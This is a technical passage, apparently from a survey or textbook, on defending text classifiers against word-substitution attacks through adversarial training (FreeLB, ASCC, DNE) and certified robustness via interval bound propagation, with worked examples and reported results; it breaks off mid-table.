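Ivgi and Berant found that adding four to eight randomly altered copies of each training text, without searching for the most harmful changes, gave about the same robustness as offline augmentation, or better, and training was about ten times faster. This is compatible with Jia and colleagues' finding that random substitutions are far too weak, because Ivgi and Berant compared random copies with offline augmentation, which is itself a weak defence, and filtered synonyms more strictly. In the setting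 of Jia and colleagues, every word with a neighbour may change at once, so a handful of random copies is unlikely to include anything close to the worst combination.

### Moving word vectors inside a ball

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow brought adversarial training to text classification in 2017 by ignoring the words and changing their vectors. If v(x) is the list of all word vectors in a text, the attacker may add any r whose length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most ε:

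max over r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, v(x) + r, y)

The set of permitted r is a ball, so the image methods work again. The procedure computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the word vectors, moves them a distance ε in its direction and trains on the result. This requires one extra forward and backward pass and no list of synonyms. The method first rescales the word vectors to a standard size, since otherwise the network could make ε insignificant by learning longer vectors.

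A ball around a word's embedding is a poor match for the set of words that could replace it. In the small classifier, "fine" lies 0.22 from "good" and "great" lies 0.28 away. A ball of radius 0.1 around "good" contains neither, so training inside it gives no direct protection against a swap. A ball of radius 0.28 just reaches "great", but it also contains the point (1.0, 0.22), where the classifier's score is only 0.04, compared with 0.2 for "great". Training would then have to protect against a point worse than any actual substitute. In 300 dimensions, the ball has far more room for such points.

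With a small radius, the method mainly teaches the network to ignore tiny changes in its input. This keeps it from fitting the training texts too closely and can make it more accurate on new ones. Wang and colleagues note that this was the purpose of the early work. The effect on robustness was modest. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) tried radii from 0.1 to 1, and the best result raised an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack from 1.0% to 20.1%. Training on the word-level version of HotFlip raised it to 72.5%.

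FreeLB, by Zhu and colleagues, takes several small steps inside the ball instead of one large one. If δ is the current change to the vectors, g the gradient of the loss there and α the step size, each step is

δ ← project( δ + α · g / ‖g‖ )

where "project" shortens δ to length ε if it has become longer. FreeLB then trains on the points from the different steps as one enlarged batch. It too aimed at better accuracy on ordinary text, according to Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*.

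In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) asked what would happen if the ball were larger. FreeLB typically uses ε = 0.01. They trained BERT on AG News with different limits and attacked it with TextFooler:

| Limit ε | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95.4 | 30.5 |
| 0.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 |
| 1 | 94.9 | 45.8 |
| none | 94.9 | 45.8 |

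The last two rows agree because each step has length α. After t steps, δ can't be longer than t × α, so a limit at or above that length has no effect. The number of steps then determines how far the search can go. FreeLB++, the improved version, has no limit and takes 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB.

In their main comparison on AG News, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 19.1% without a defence, 31.6% with FreeLB and 51.5% with FreeLB++. Clean accuracy rose from 94.5% to 95.1%. On IMDB, the accuracies under attack were 10.3%, 29.4% and 45.3%. But FreeLB++ did no better than FreeLB against BERT-Attack on AG News (41.8% against 43.9%), so the larger search region does not help against every kind of swap. Li and colleagues also let the attackers change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB, which is a much easier test than letting every word change.

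Clean accuracy peaked at five steps and accuracy under attack at 30, and each fell with more steps. Li and colleagues suggest that too many steps make the altered vectors too unlike the originals to be useful for training. The small limit had been sensible for images, where people can't see a small change, but on text it had kept the search from reaching even the nearest synonyms.

### Searching between a word and its synonyms

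Jia and colleagues had remarked in 2019 that PGD could work on text if one replaced each set of word vectors with a continuous region around them. The tightest such region without dents is the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the vectors:

v̂ = w₁e(s₁) + w₂e(s₂) + … + wₖe(sₖ)

Here s₁, …, sₖ are the words in the substitution set, and the weights w₁, …, wₖ are at least 0 and add up to 1. In the small classifier, the hull is the triangle with "good", "great" and "fine" at its corners. With equal weights, the point is (1.0, 0.47), which has a score of 0.53. The score depends only on z₂ throughout this triangle, so a search for the highest loss shifts all the weight to "great" and ends on a real word. In a deep network, the worst point may lie inside the hull and not correspond to a real word.

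Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), the method of Dong and colleagues, adds a penalty to discourage such in-between points. For each training text, it proceeds as follows:

1. Give every permitted word at every position an unrestricted number, and turn the numbers at each position into weights with the softmax function, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1.
2. Compute the averaged vectors and the network's class probabilities for them.
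3. Adjust the numbers to move these probabilities as far as possible from those for the original text, minus a penalty on the entropy of the weights. Entropy is largest when the weights are equal and zero when one word has all the weight.
4. After ten rounds of adjustment, update the network and its word vectors to reduce both the loss on the original text and the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

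The penalty raised the accuracy of a CNN trained this way on IMDB under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7% at the strength Dong and colleagues chose. A still larger penalty raised accuracy under PWWS further but lowered it under the genetic attack, presumably because the search then settles on a word too early and misses more damaging combinations. Training time is moderate for small models, at about two hours for an LSTM on IMDB using one GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card.

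ASCC also changes which word vectors the network learns. In the ball method, the added r does not depend on the synonyms' vectors, so an update moves only the vectors of the words in the text. A weighted average depends on the vectors of all the permitted words, so one update can move all of them. To test how much of the benefit came from the vectors, Dong and colleagues froze the finished vectors and trained a new LSTM on top in the ordinary way. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for standard GloVe vectors, although its clean accuracy was about four points lower. Much of the LSTM's weakness apparently came from its word vectors rather than the layers above them.

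### Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble

Zhou and colleagues also work with weighted averages, but start from random ones. Their method, Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of producing random positive numbers that add up to 1. One setting controls how evenly DNE spreads the weight, from putting it all on a single word to giving every word the same share. Starting from this random average, DNE takes several gradient steps towards a higher loss and trains on the points it passes along the way.

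When DNE classifies a text, it again replaces each word with a random average of its synonyms. It does this 16 times and combines the network's predictions, giving more weight to the confident ones. If an attacker has replaced "good" with "great", DNE averages over the synonyms of "great", some of which may not be synonyms of "good". The network would then receive points that training did not cover. DNE therefore extends the training region to include the synonyms of a word's synonyms, with less than half the expected weight of the direct synonyms.

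Zhou and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time on IMDB to find out which ones matter. The table gives the full method's accuracy and the change, in percentage points, after each removal. The genetic attack in the last column ran without a language model to reject unlikely words, which makes it the strongest of their attacks.

| Version | Clean | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
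| Full DNE | 86.2 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| Without neighbours of neighbours | −0.1 | −14.2 | −45.0 |
| Without the gradient search | +1.6 | −7.8 | −34.6 |
| Without updating all synonyms' vectors together | 0.0 | −4.2 | −12.8 |
| Without combining several predictions | −0.4 | −1.8 | −9.4 |

Random averages alone are clearly not enough, since removing the gradient search lowered accuracy under the genetic attack by almost 35 points. The 45-point drop from removing the larger region is harder to interpret. DNE needs that region partly because it averages over the synonyms of whatever word the attacker has put in, so the figure may not apply to a method that classifies the text as it stands. Following neighbours too far also carries some risk, because long enough chains connect "good" to "bad". Zhou and colleagues stop after two links and found that giving the more distant words greater weight usually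 lowered clean accuracy.

Both ASCC and DNE depend on knowing which words the attacker will use. Li and colleagues tested this with BERT on AG News by taking the attacker's synonyms from counter-fitted vectors and the defender's from ordinary GloVe vectors. Under TextFooler, DNE's accuracy fell from 44.9% with the attacker's list to 28.7% with the GloVe list. ASCC's fell from 39.0% to 28.2%, not far above the 19.1% of an undefended BERT. FreeLB++ avoids this problem because it uses no synonym list, which may explain much of its lead in their comparison.

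### Why BERT needs no special treatment

Adversarial training requires only that the training program can compute the loss on an altered text and, for most of these methods, the gradient of that loss with respect to the word vectors. Any network trained in the usual way allows both. The number of layers and the use of self-attention don't matter, because the search for altered texts uses only the loss and its gradient. IBP, by contrast, has to bound the result of every operation inside the network.

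The changes needed for BERT are small. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so a word may have several vectors. Yoo and Qi average over the pieces when they rank the words. A2T then tries the substitutes as real text, so the new word can have more pieces than the old one.

Adversarial training makes BERT considerably harder to fool. On SNLI, Zhou and colleagues raised its accuracy under the genetic attack from 19.9% to 58.2% by training on altered texts, which lowered clean accuracy by about one point. DNE reached 61.6%. Clean accuracy can fall much further, however. Dong and colleagues report that ASCC raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the same attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%.

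Better pretraining does not remove the need for a defence. In Yoo and Qi's experiments, RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained more thoroughly, was more accurate than BERT on clean IMDB reviews. Without adversarial training, the A2T attack fooled RoBERTa less often than it fooled BERT (34.3% against 42.9%), but TextFooler fooled RoBERTa more often (95.2% against 85.0%). Training RoBERTa with A2T lowered these rates to 12.4% for A2T and 82.4% for TextFooler.

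## Computing a guarantee with interval bounds

Adversarial training can't rule out a harmful text that its search missed. Interval bound propagation (IBP) often can, by carrying a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network. For text, the method must start from a region that contains the word vectors of every permitted text.

### A box around the substitutes

For images, the starting region is already a box. The vectors of a word and its substitutes are separate points, so Jia and colleagues take the smallest box that contains all of them. With e(w)ⱼ for the j-th number in the vector of word w, the limits at position i are

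lower limit = min over w in S(x, i) of e(w)ⱼ

upper limit = max over w in S(x, i) of e(w)ⱼ

In the small classifier, "good", "great" and "fine" have z₁ values of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, and z₂ values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. The box therefore runs from 0.8 to 1.2 in z₁ and from 0.3 to 0.6 in z₂.

A longer text has one such box for each position. For a review of 200 words with nine choices for each word, the program looks up 1,800 vectors, although the review has about 10¹⁹¹ possible versions. The boxes cover all these versions because the choice at one position doesn't affect the choices at the others.

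The intervals also cover points that correspond to no text. The corner (0.8, 0.3) takes its z₁ from "fine" and its z₂ from "great", and no word in the list has that vector. A certificate has to hold at such points too, so a large box makes certification harder. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the method relies on similar words having similar vectors. If the vectors were arbitrary, nothing would limit how poor the approximation could get.

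### A simplex for a limited number of swaps

A box can't represent a limit on how many words are swapped, because it gives every number its own range, independent of the others. If it contains the text with only the first word changed and the text with only the second changed, it also contains the text with both changed. The same holds for every position, so a box built to cover every single-word swap also contains the text with every word replaced.

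Huang and colleagues therefore use a different region when the attacker has a budget δ. Let v₀ be the list of all word vectors in the original text, and let v₁, …, v_M be the lists for the M texts that differ from it by a single swap. The region, which they call a simplex, consists of all weighted averages of v₀ and the M points

v₀ + δ(vₘ − v₀), for m = 1, …, M

Each of these corner points lies in the direction of one swap, but δ times as far out.

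The simplex contains every text within the budget, because each such text is an average of corner points. If a text has exactly δ swaps at different positions, its vectors are v₀ plus the δ differences vₘ − v₀ for those swaps, since each swap changes a different part of the list. Averaging the δ matching corner points gives the same result, because each corner point is v₀ plus one of these differences multiplied by δ, and averaging divides that difference by δ. If the text has fewer than δ swaps, v₀ fills the remaining places in the average.

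For example, suppose a classifier adds up one contribution per word and gives a text a score of 1.0. One possible word swap lowers the score by 0.3, and nine others, all at different positions, lower it by 0.1 each. The attacker can make at most three swaps.

| Region | Largest drop | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Box (all ten swaps at once) | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Simplex (the worst swap, three times over) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
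| Texts with up to three swaps | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of the two regions, only the simplex gives a certificate. It still overstates the possible drop, because it contains a point where the worst swap counts three times, and no text corresponds to that point. With a budget of five, the simplex would allow a drop of 1.5, which is a looser bound than the box gives. A certificate from either region is valid because both contain every permitted text.

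The same stretching happens to real word vectors. If "good" is one word of a longer review and the budget is three swaps, the corner point for "great" moves "good" to (1.6, −0.1), three times as far away as "great" is. The distances between synonyms therefore matter a lot. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving their classifier counter-fitted vectors, in which synonyms lie closer together, instead of GloVe vectors. For a classifier trained in the ordinary way and a budget of one swap, the number of sentences that IBP could certify rose by up to 33.2%.

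The number of corner points stays small at any budget. The film-review sentence with 205 possible typos has 206 corner points, even though a budget of three typos allows more than 1.4 million texts.

### Carrying the limits through a layer

Most of the work in a network consists of multiplying by a matrix W and adding constants b, which mathematicians call an affine map. Convolutions and averages are affine maps too. Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre μ, halfway between the limits, and its radius r, half the distance between them. The new centre and radius are

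μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. The centre goes through the layer like an ordinary input. For the radius, the worst case is that every input number deviates from its centre in whichever direction pushes the output further out, so all the deviations add up whatever the signs of the weights.

In the small classifier, the box has its centre at (1.0, 0.45) and radii of 0.2 and 0.15. The first layer computes z₁ − z₂ and z₁ + z₂:

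| Number | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ − z₂ | 0.55 | 0.35 | [0.2, 0.9] |
| z₁ + z₂ | 1.45 | 0.35 | [1.1, 1.8] |

An activation function such as ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to the lower and upper limits of the input gives the lower and upper limits of the output. For example, ReLU turns the interval [−0.3, 0.5] into [0, 0.5]. The two intervals in the table contain only positive numbers, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, with h₁ in [0.2, 0.9] and h₂ in [1.1, 1.8].

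The last layer computes s = h₂ − h₁ − 0.4. The centre of s is 1.45 − 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.5 and its radius is 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7, so IBP bounds s between −0.2 and 1.2. The three words' actual scores are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, so the bounds are valid but more than twice as far apart as necessary. Because the lower bound is below 0, IBP cannot certify the prediction, even though all three scores are positive.

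When the input region is a simplex, Huang and colleagues bound the first layer by running each corner point through it and taking the smallest and largest value of each output. This works because an affine map takes its largest and smallest values on a simplex at the corners, and an increasing activation function preserves their order. From the second layer on, they use the ordinary interval rules.

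### Products and softmax

These two rules are enough for bag-of-words models and CNNs. LSTMs and attention also multiply computed values together, which requires additional rules that Jia and colleagues worked out.

If x lies in [l₁, u₁] and y in [l₂, u₂], the smallest and largest possible values of x · y are among the four products l₁l₂, l₁u₂, u₁l₂ and u₁u₂. For any fixed y, the product changes at a constant rate as x changes, so its extremes lie at the ends of x's interval, and the same holds with x and y exchanged. In the textbook's example, the intervals are [−1, 1] and [−3, −2]. The four products are 3, 2, −3 and −2, so x · y lies in [−3, 3]. Multiplying only the two lower limits together and the two upper limits together would give a lower limit of 3 and an upper limit of −2, which is not a valid interval.

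The dot product of two vectors is a sum of products, so IBP bounds it by adding the intervals of those products. Both factors in each product can vary, whereas in an affine map one of them is a fixed weight.

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight of item c is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the other scores are as low as possible:

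upper limit = exp(u_c) / ( exp(u_c) + sum over j ≠ c of exp(l_j) )

Swapping the u's and l's gives the lower limit. Large scores make the exponentials overflow, so Jia and colleagues bound the logarithm of each weight with standard numerically stable routines and take the exponential at the end.

### LSTMs and attention

An LSTM has a memory state c and an output h, which it updates at every word. In the notation of Du, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Cert-RNN*, slightly simplified, the update is

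c′ = σ(f) · c + σ(i) · tanh(g)

h′ = σ(o) · tanh(c′)

The numbers f, i, g and o each come from an affine map of the current word vector and the previous output. σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, and both functions are increasing. Every operation in the update therefore already has an interval rule.

As an example of one step with made-up limits, suppose c lies in [−0.2, 0.4], σ(f) in [0.5, 0.9], σ(i) in [0.3, 0.6] and tanh(g) in [0.1, 0.5]. The four products for σ(f) · c are −0.10, 0.20, −0.18 and 0.36, so this term lies in [−0.18, 0.36]. The other term, σ(i) · tanh(g), lies in [0.03, 0.30]. The new state therefore lies in [−0.15, 0.66], and its interval has widened from 0.60 to 0.81. An LSTM that reads a 200-word review takes 200 of these steps. Jia and colleagues suggest that slack grows along long chains of calculation, which would explain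 why their LSTMs were harder to certify than their other models.

Attention computes a score for each pair of words as the dot product of two vectors. Softmax turns these scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the other words' vectors. Each of these operations also has a rule for computing interval bounds on its output.

The bounds can be very loose, however. Suppose a word attends to three others and each attention score lies in [0, 1]. After softmax, each weight lies between 0.155 and 0.576. If the value being averaged is exactly 2 for all three words, their weighted average must also be 2. But IBP bounds the three products separately and adds them, which puts the output between 0.93 and 3.46, because IBP doesn't use the fact that the weights add up to 1.

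Each operation has its own rule, so a program can apply the rules to any network built from these operations. The resulting bounds are always valid, but they may be too loose to be useful.

### From limits to a certificate

When a classifier produces a single score s and the correct label is "positive", a lower limit above 0 guarantees that no permitted text gets a negative score. With several classes, IBP checks whether the lower limit of the correct class is above the upper limits of all the others. In the textbook's two-class example, the second class always has the higher logit if the intervals are [0.1, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.4]. If the second interval is [0.15, 0.4] instead, the two overlap and IBP can't guarantee which logit is higher.

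Comparing finished logits wastes some precision when the same number feeds into both of them. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the last layer with the comparison, so that IBP bounds the difference between two logits directly. Suppose h₁ lies in [0.2, 0.9] and h₂ in [1.4, 1.5], and a classifier computes

positive logit = 3h₂

negative logit = h₁ + 2h₂ + 0.4

Bounding the logits separately gives at least 4.2 for the positive logit and at most 4.3 for the negative one, which does not certify the text. But the positive logit minus the negative logit is h₂ − h₁ − 0.4, which is at least 1.4 − 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.1, and this does certify it. The separate bounds are looser because they set h₂ to 1.4 in one logit and to 1.5 in the other.

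The same limits bound the loss. In the small classifier, a lower limit of −0.2 on s means the loss is at most 0.80 on every permitted text, while the true worst case, "great", has a loss of 0.60. Certified training minimises the upper limit on the loss.

A certificate applies to the text from which the bounds were calculated. Researchers measure certified accuracy starting from unaltered test texts, but a classifier in use may receive a text that an attacker has already altered. IBP can then certify only the versions reachable from the altered text. These include the original if every substitution can be reversed, but substitutions based on nearest neighbours can't always be. For example, "great" can be among the eight nearest neighbours of "good" even if eight other words are closer to "great" than "good" is.

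### Why a certificate is always correct

A verification method is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies everything that is true. IBP is sound but not complete.

The proof of soundness goes one layer at a time. Pick any permitted text.

1. Its word vectors lie in the starting box or simplex, by construction.
2. Suppose that all its numbers in some layer lie within their limits. Each interval rule gives limits that hold for every combination of inputs within the old limits. The combination that this text produces is one of them, so its numbers in the next layer lie within the new limits.
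3. Repeating step 2 up to the last layer shows that its logits lie within the final limits.

If the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limits for all the other classes, every text in the perturbation set gets the correct label, because the limits apply to all of them. This holds regardless of how many texts are in the set, how many layers the network has or how an attacker searches.

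A failed certificate doesn't show that a harmful swap exists, because the final limits may include scores that no permitted text can reach, such as the small classifier's −0.2.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 instead of 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that use rounding errors to change their behaviour on a particular machine, and none of the verification methods they tested detected the change. This is a serious problem if the network comes from someone untrustworthy. For a classifier the defender trained, rounding should matter only when a lower limit is very close to 0.

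### Where the slack comes from

The simplest case of slack is a network that computes x + (−x). The answer is always 0, but if x lies in [0, 1], then −x lies in [−1, 0], and adding the two intervals gives [−1, 1]. An interval doesn't record which x produced which value, so the sum includes cases in which x is 1 in one place and 0 in the other. The textbook calls intervals non-relational because they keep the range of each number but lose the relations between numbers.

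The same thing happens in the small classifier. For s to reach −0.2, h₂ would have to be 1.1 and h₁ 0.9. Within the box, h₂ is 1.1 only if z₁ is 0.8, and h₁ is 0.9 only if z₁ is 1.2, but one word can't have both values of z₁.

All the slack arises inside the network, when IBP computes limits for h₁ and h₂ separately and then combines them. The box contains many points that aren't words, but they don't widen the range of the score. Everywhere in the box the score s equals 2z₂ − 0.4, and z₂ runs from 0.3 to 0.6, so the true range of s over the whole box is [0.2, 0.8], the same as over the three words.

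Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give a formula for this slack in networks without activation functions. If a network multiplies first by W₁ and then by W₂, and the input box has radius r, then

true radius of the output = |W₂W₁| r

radius computed by IBP = |W₂| |W₁| r

In the true radius, positive and negative weights can cancel before the minus signs disappear. IBP removes the minus signs layer by layer, so nothing cancels. The formula applies to the small classifier as well, because its ReLUs pass everything in the box on unchanged:

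| Input | Radius in the box | True effect on s per unit | Effect in IBP per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.20 | 0 | 2 |
| z₂ | 0.15 | 2 | 2 |

Since z₁ raises h₁ and h₂ equally, it has no effect on their difference, s. The true radius of s is therefore 2 × 0.15 = 0.3. IBP counts the radius of z₁ twice, once for h₁ and once for h₂, which adds 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 and gives a radius of 0.7.

Mao and colleagues also prove that the slack disappears in a two-layer network of this kind exactly when all the paths from any given input to any given output push that output in the same direction. The two paths from z₂ to s both raise s, one because z₂ raises h₂ and the other because it lowers h₁, so z₂ causes no slack. The two paths from z₁ push s in opposite directions. Ordinary training does not discourage opposing paths, which are often useful because they let a network compare one number with another.

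When ReLUs switch on and off inside the box, the true range is harder to compute, but IBP still overestimates it. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with a small network with two logits. Over the whole input region, the wrong logit stays at least 0.3 below the correct one, so the network is robust there. IBP's bounds allow the wrong logit to exceed the correct one by as much as 0.6, so IBP can't prove that robustness.

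### Whether a better network could avoid it

In principle, a suitable network can avoid most of the slack in interval bounds. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) proves that for any robust classifier, there is a network that computes nearly the same function and can be certified with interval bounds. According to the textbook, building this network probably takes effort exponential in the size of the input domain.

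Interval arithmetic also can't fully certify some simple datasets, whichever ReLU network is used. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows this with a dataset of three points on a line, each surrounded by a stretch that should get the same label as the point. A network with one hidden layer can classify all three stretches correctly, but for every ReLU network there is some interval inside these stretches for which interval arithmetic can't prove the right label.

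The two theorems are compatible. The negative one applies when proofs must hold arbitrarily close to the border between two classes, while the positive one allows a small error, which matters only near a border. For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues have a stronger negative result that holds even with a gap between the regions to be proved. If nine or more points lie two units apart on a line with alternating labels, no such network can have a proof that holds within 0.5 of each point, even though the regions around neighbouring points are a full unit apart.

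These results suggest that part of the difficulty lies in interval arithmetic itself and that better training can't remove all of it. They don't show that certificates for word swaps must fail, because they are about intervals on a line, while a word list is a finite set of points that may lie well away from any border.

### Taking the intervals later

A defender can remove some slack without changing the network, by treating the words as separate points for as long as possible. In the small classifier, this means running each of the three words through the first layer before taking any limits:

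| Word | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| great | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| fine | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Interval | [0.2, 0.9] | [1.4, 1.5] |

The interval for h₁ is the same as before, but the one for h₂ has shrunk from [1.1, 1.8] to [1.4, 1.5]. The three words differ a lot in both z₁ and z₂, but "great" has a high z₁ and a low z₂ while "fine" has the reverse, so their sums are nearly equal. The box around the original vectors also included points where z₁ and z₂ were both high or both low, which made the earlier interval for h₂ wider.

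The lower limit of s is now 1.4 − 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.1 and the upper limit is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.9. Since the lower limit is above 0, we have a certificate that neither "great" nor "fine" can change the prediction. The lower limit is still below the true minimum of 0.2 because it combines the h₁ of "great" with the h₂ of "fine".

For a one-word text, running the classifier three times would settle the question more directly. Interval bounds are more useful for longer texts. Suppose a network applies the first layer to each word separately and then averages h₁ and h₂ over the text. If a review has thirty words, each with these same three choices, the averages still lie in [0.2, 0.9] and [1.4, 1.5], and s is still at least 0.1. At most ninety runs of the first layer, one for each choice at each position, certify all 200 trillion versions of the review. Averaging over positions does not itself loosen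 the bounds, because an attacker with no limit on the number of substitutions can choose each word independently.

The program can track each word separately only until the network combines information from different positions. After that, it would have to track combinations of words, which quickly become too numerous. Jia and colleagues place a learned layer between the pretrained word vectors and the rest of the network, and take the box after this layer. A CNN trained this way reached 72.5% certified accuracy on their development reviews, compared with at most 52.2% when they took the box before the layer or left the layer out. They trained a new network for each arrangement, so the difference includes the effect of whatever the layer learned as well as the benefit of taking the box later.

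The simplex also works with a first layer that combines neighbouring words, such as a convolution, because its corner points are whole texts that Huang and colleagues can pass through that layer. Their film-review classifiers have one convolutional layer, followed by an average and a final affine layer, so the interval rules apply only to the last two steps. This helps keep the limits tight, but the researchers expect them to loosen in deeper networks.

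Splitting the perturbation set also tightens the limits. If the defender puts "great" in its own set, the box around "good" and "fine" runs from 0.8 to 1.0 in z₁ and from 0.5 to 0.6 in z₂, and plain IBP gives s a lower limit of 0.4. The score of "great" alone is 0.2. Both values are above 0, so the two calculations together certify the full set, which a single box could not do. Many exact verification programs use this method, splitting the cases that fail until each one has a proof or yields a counterexample. In a long text, however, splitting at every position again means checking every combination.

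Other methods keep track of relations between numbers by using linear functions of the input as limits, which gives tighter results for more computation.

### What a certificate costs

IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the classifier, because an affine layer needs one multiplication by W for the centre and one by |W| for the radius, and an activation function needs two evaluations, one at each limit. A product needs four multiplications instead of one.

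The computation IBP needs does not depend on the number of texts in the perturbation set. For the AG News item with the most possible typos, a budget of two allows 260,282 texts, and an exhaustive check runs the classifier on every one. The simplex for the same item has 722 corner points. IBP runs these through the first layer only, then needs two passes through the remaining layers. Raising the budget to three would add more than 62 million texts to the exhaustive check, which Huang and colleagues found infeasible. For IBP, the larger budget only moves the corner points further out.

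Computing a certificate is also much faster than searching for an attack. Using a CNN trained for certification, Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 IMDB reviews in 5 seconds, while their genetic attack took more than three hours. A defender who wants to know which answers to trust can therefore compute a certificate for every incoming text, but running the attack on every text would hardly be practical.

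Exact verification takes much longer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) notes that it is NP-hard, and exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the problem. For their image classifiers, Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver up to ten minutes per image. When it ran out of time, they tried an approximate method, and if that failed too, they counted the image as vulnerable. According to the textbook, by 2021 exact solvers could handle networks with around a hundred thousand ReLUs, while approximate methods that carry whole regions through the network could handle a million neurons.

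IBP is also fast enough to compute the limits for every example at every step of training, while an exact solver would be far too slow.

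## Training a classifier so that its bounds stay tight

A network trained in the ordinary way almost never passes the interval test, even when it is robust. Huang and colleagues tried every combination of up to three synonym substitutions and found that their ordinary classifier withstood all of them on 69.8% of film-review sentences, yet IBP failed to verify most sentences. Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of IMDB reviews for an ordinary CNN. Certified training penalises wide intervals, which ordinary training does not, by including the upper bound on the loss in the training objective.

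### Putting the bound into the loss

Let L be the ordinary loss on a text and L̄ the upper limit on the loss over its whole perturbation set. To compute L̄, the program sets the correct class's logit to its lower limit and every other logit to its upper limit, and then applies cross-entropy as usual. Jia and colleagues minimise the average over the training texts of

(1 − κ) · L + κ · L̄

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. They settled on κ = 0.8 for IMDB and 0.5 for SNLI. In the small classifier, the loss on "good" is 0.44 and its upper limit is 0.80, so with κ = 0.8 the objective is 0.2 × 0.44 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.73.

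Huang and colleagues use the same sum but attach κ to the other term, κ · L + (1 − κ) · L̄. Their final value of 0.25 therefore gives the bound 75% of the weight, about as much as in the IMDB experiments. Below, κ always means the weight on the bound.

The interval rules use only multiplication, addition, minimum and maximum, so the program can compute the gradient of L̄ with respect to the weights in the usual way. Jia and colleagues report that one pass through the training data takes two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

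### Growing the box

At the start of training, the intervals of a full-size box are too wide to be very useful. Mao and colleagues measure this with a ratio they call tightness, the true radius of the output divided by the radius IBP computes. A tightness of 1 means IBP's radius is exact, and the small classifier has a tightness of 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. For a two-layer network without activation functions, with random starting weights and 500 numbers between the layers, they calculate an expected tightness of 0.056, so IBP's intervals are about 18 times too wide. Tightness shrinks exponentially as layers are added.

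Jia and colleagues therefore start with a small box, as Gowal and colleagues had done for images:

1. Begin with a box of size zero and κ = 0, which is ordinary training.
2. Over the next 20 to 40 epochs (for the IMDB models), enlarge the box steadily to full size and raise κ to its final value.
3. Keep both fixed and train on, using certified accuracy on separate development reviews to decide when to stop.

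During step 2, each side of the box lies a share p of the way from the original word's vector to its final position:

lower limit = e(xᵢ)ⱼ − p · (e(xᵢ)ⱼ − full lower limit)

The upper limit works the same way. For "good", a half-size box runs from 0.9 to 1.1 in z₁ and from 0.4 to 0.55 in z₂. The lower limit on the score s is 0.6 when p = 0, 0.2 when p = 0.5 and −0.2 when p = 1. The small classifier would pass the test until the box reached three quarters of its full size. After that, training would have to change the weights to keep the lower limit above zero. Only the full-size box gives a certificate, because the smaller ones leave out "great".

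### How the bound changes the weights

We can see what minimising L̄ does by varying c, the weight on z₁ in the first layer of the small classifier, which has been 1 until now. The first layer then computes h₁ = ReLU(c·z₁ − z₂) and h₂ = ReLU(c·z₁ + z₂).

| c | Score of "good" | Lowest score of the three words | IBP's lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
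| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The score of "good" is the same for every c from 0.5 to 1 because z₁ raises h₁ and h₂ equally, so the ordinary loss on "good" doesn't favour any of these values. The bound favours a smaller c, because IBP counts the effect of z₁ twice and reducing c reduces both counts.

When c is below 0.5, the ReLU keeps h₁ at 0 for "good", so reducing c further lowers only h₂, and the score falls. Whether this is worthwhile depends on κ. If c were the only weight to train, it would settle at 0.5 with κ = 0.2 and at 0.25 with κ = 0.8. Only c = 0.25 yields a certificate, and it reduces the classifier's confidence on the unaltered word. The lowest score of the three words is 0.2 in every row, so the classifier has become easier to certify without becoming more robust.

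Mao and colleagues prove, under some conditions on the weights, that IBP training increases the tightness of networks without activation functions. In experiments with a small CNN on CIFAR-10, IBP training raised tightness to 0.98 at the largest perturbations, while training on PGD attacks hardly changed it.

### What each part of the recipe contributes

Jia and colleagues tested the schedule by leaving out one or both of the gradual increases. The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 IMDB development reviews:

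| Schedule | Bag-of-words (%) | CNN (%) | LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
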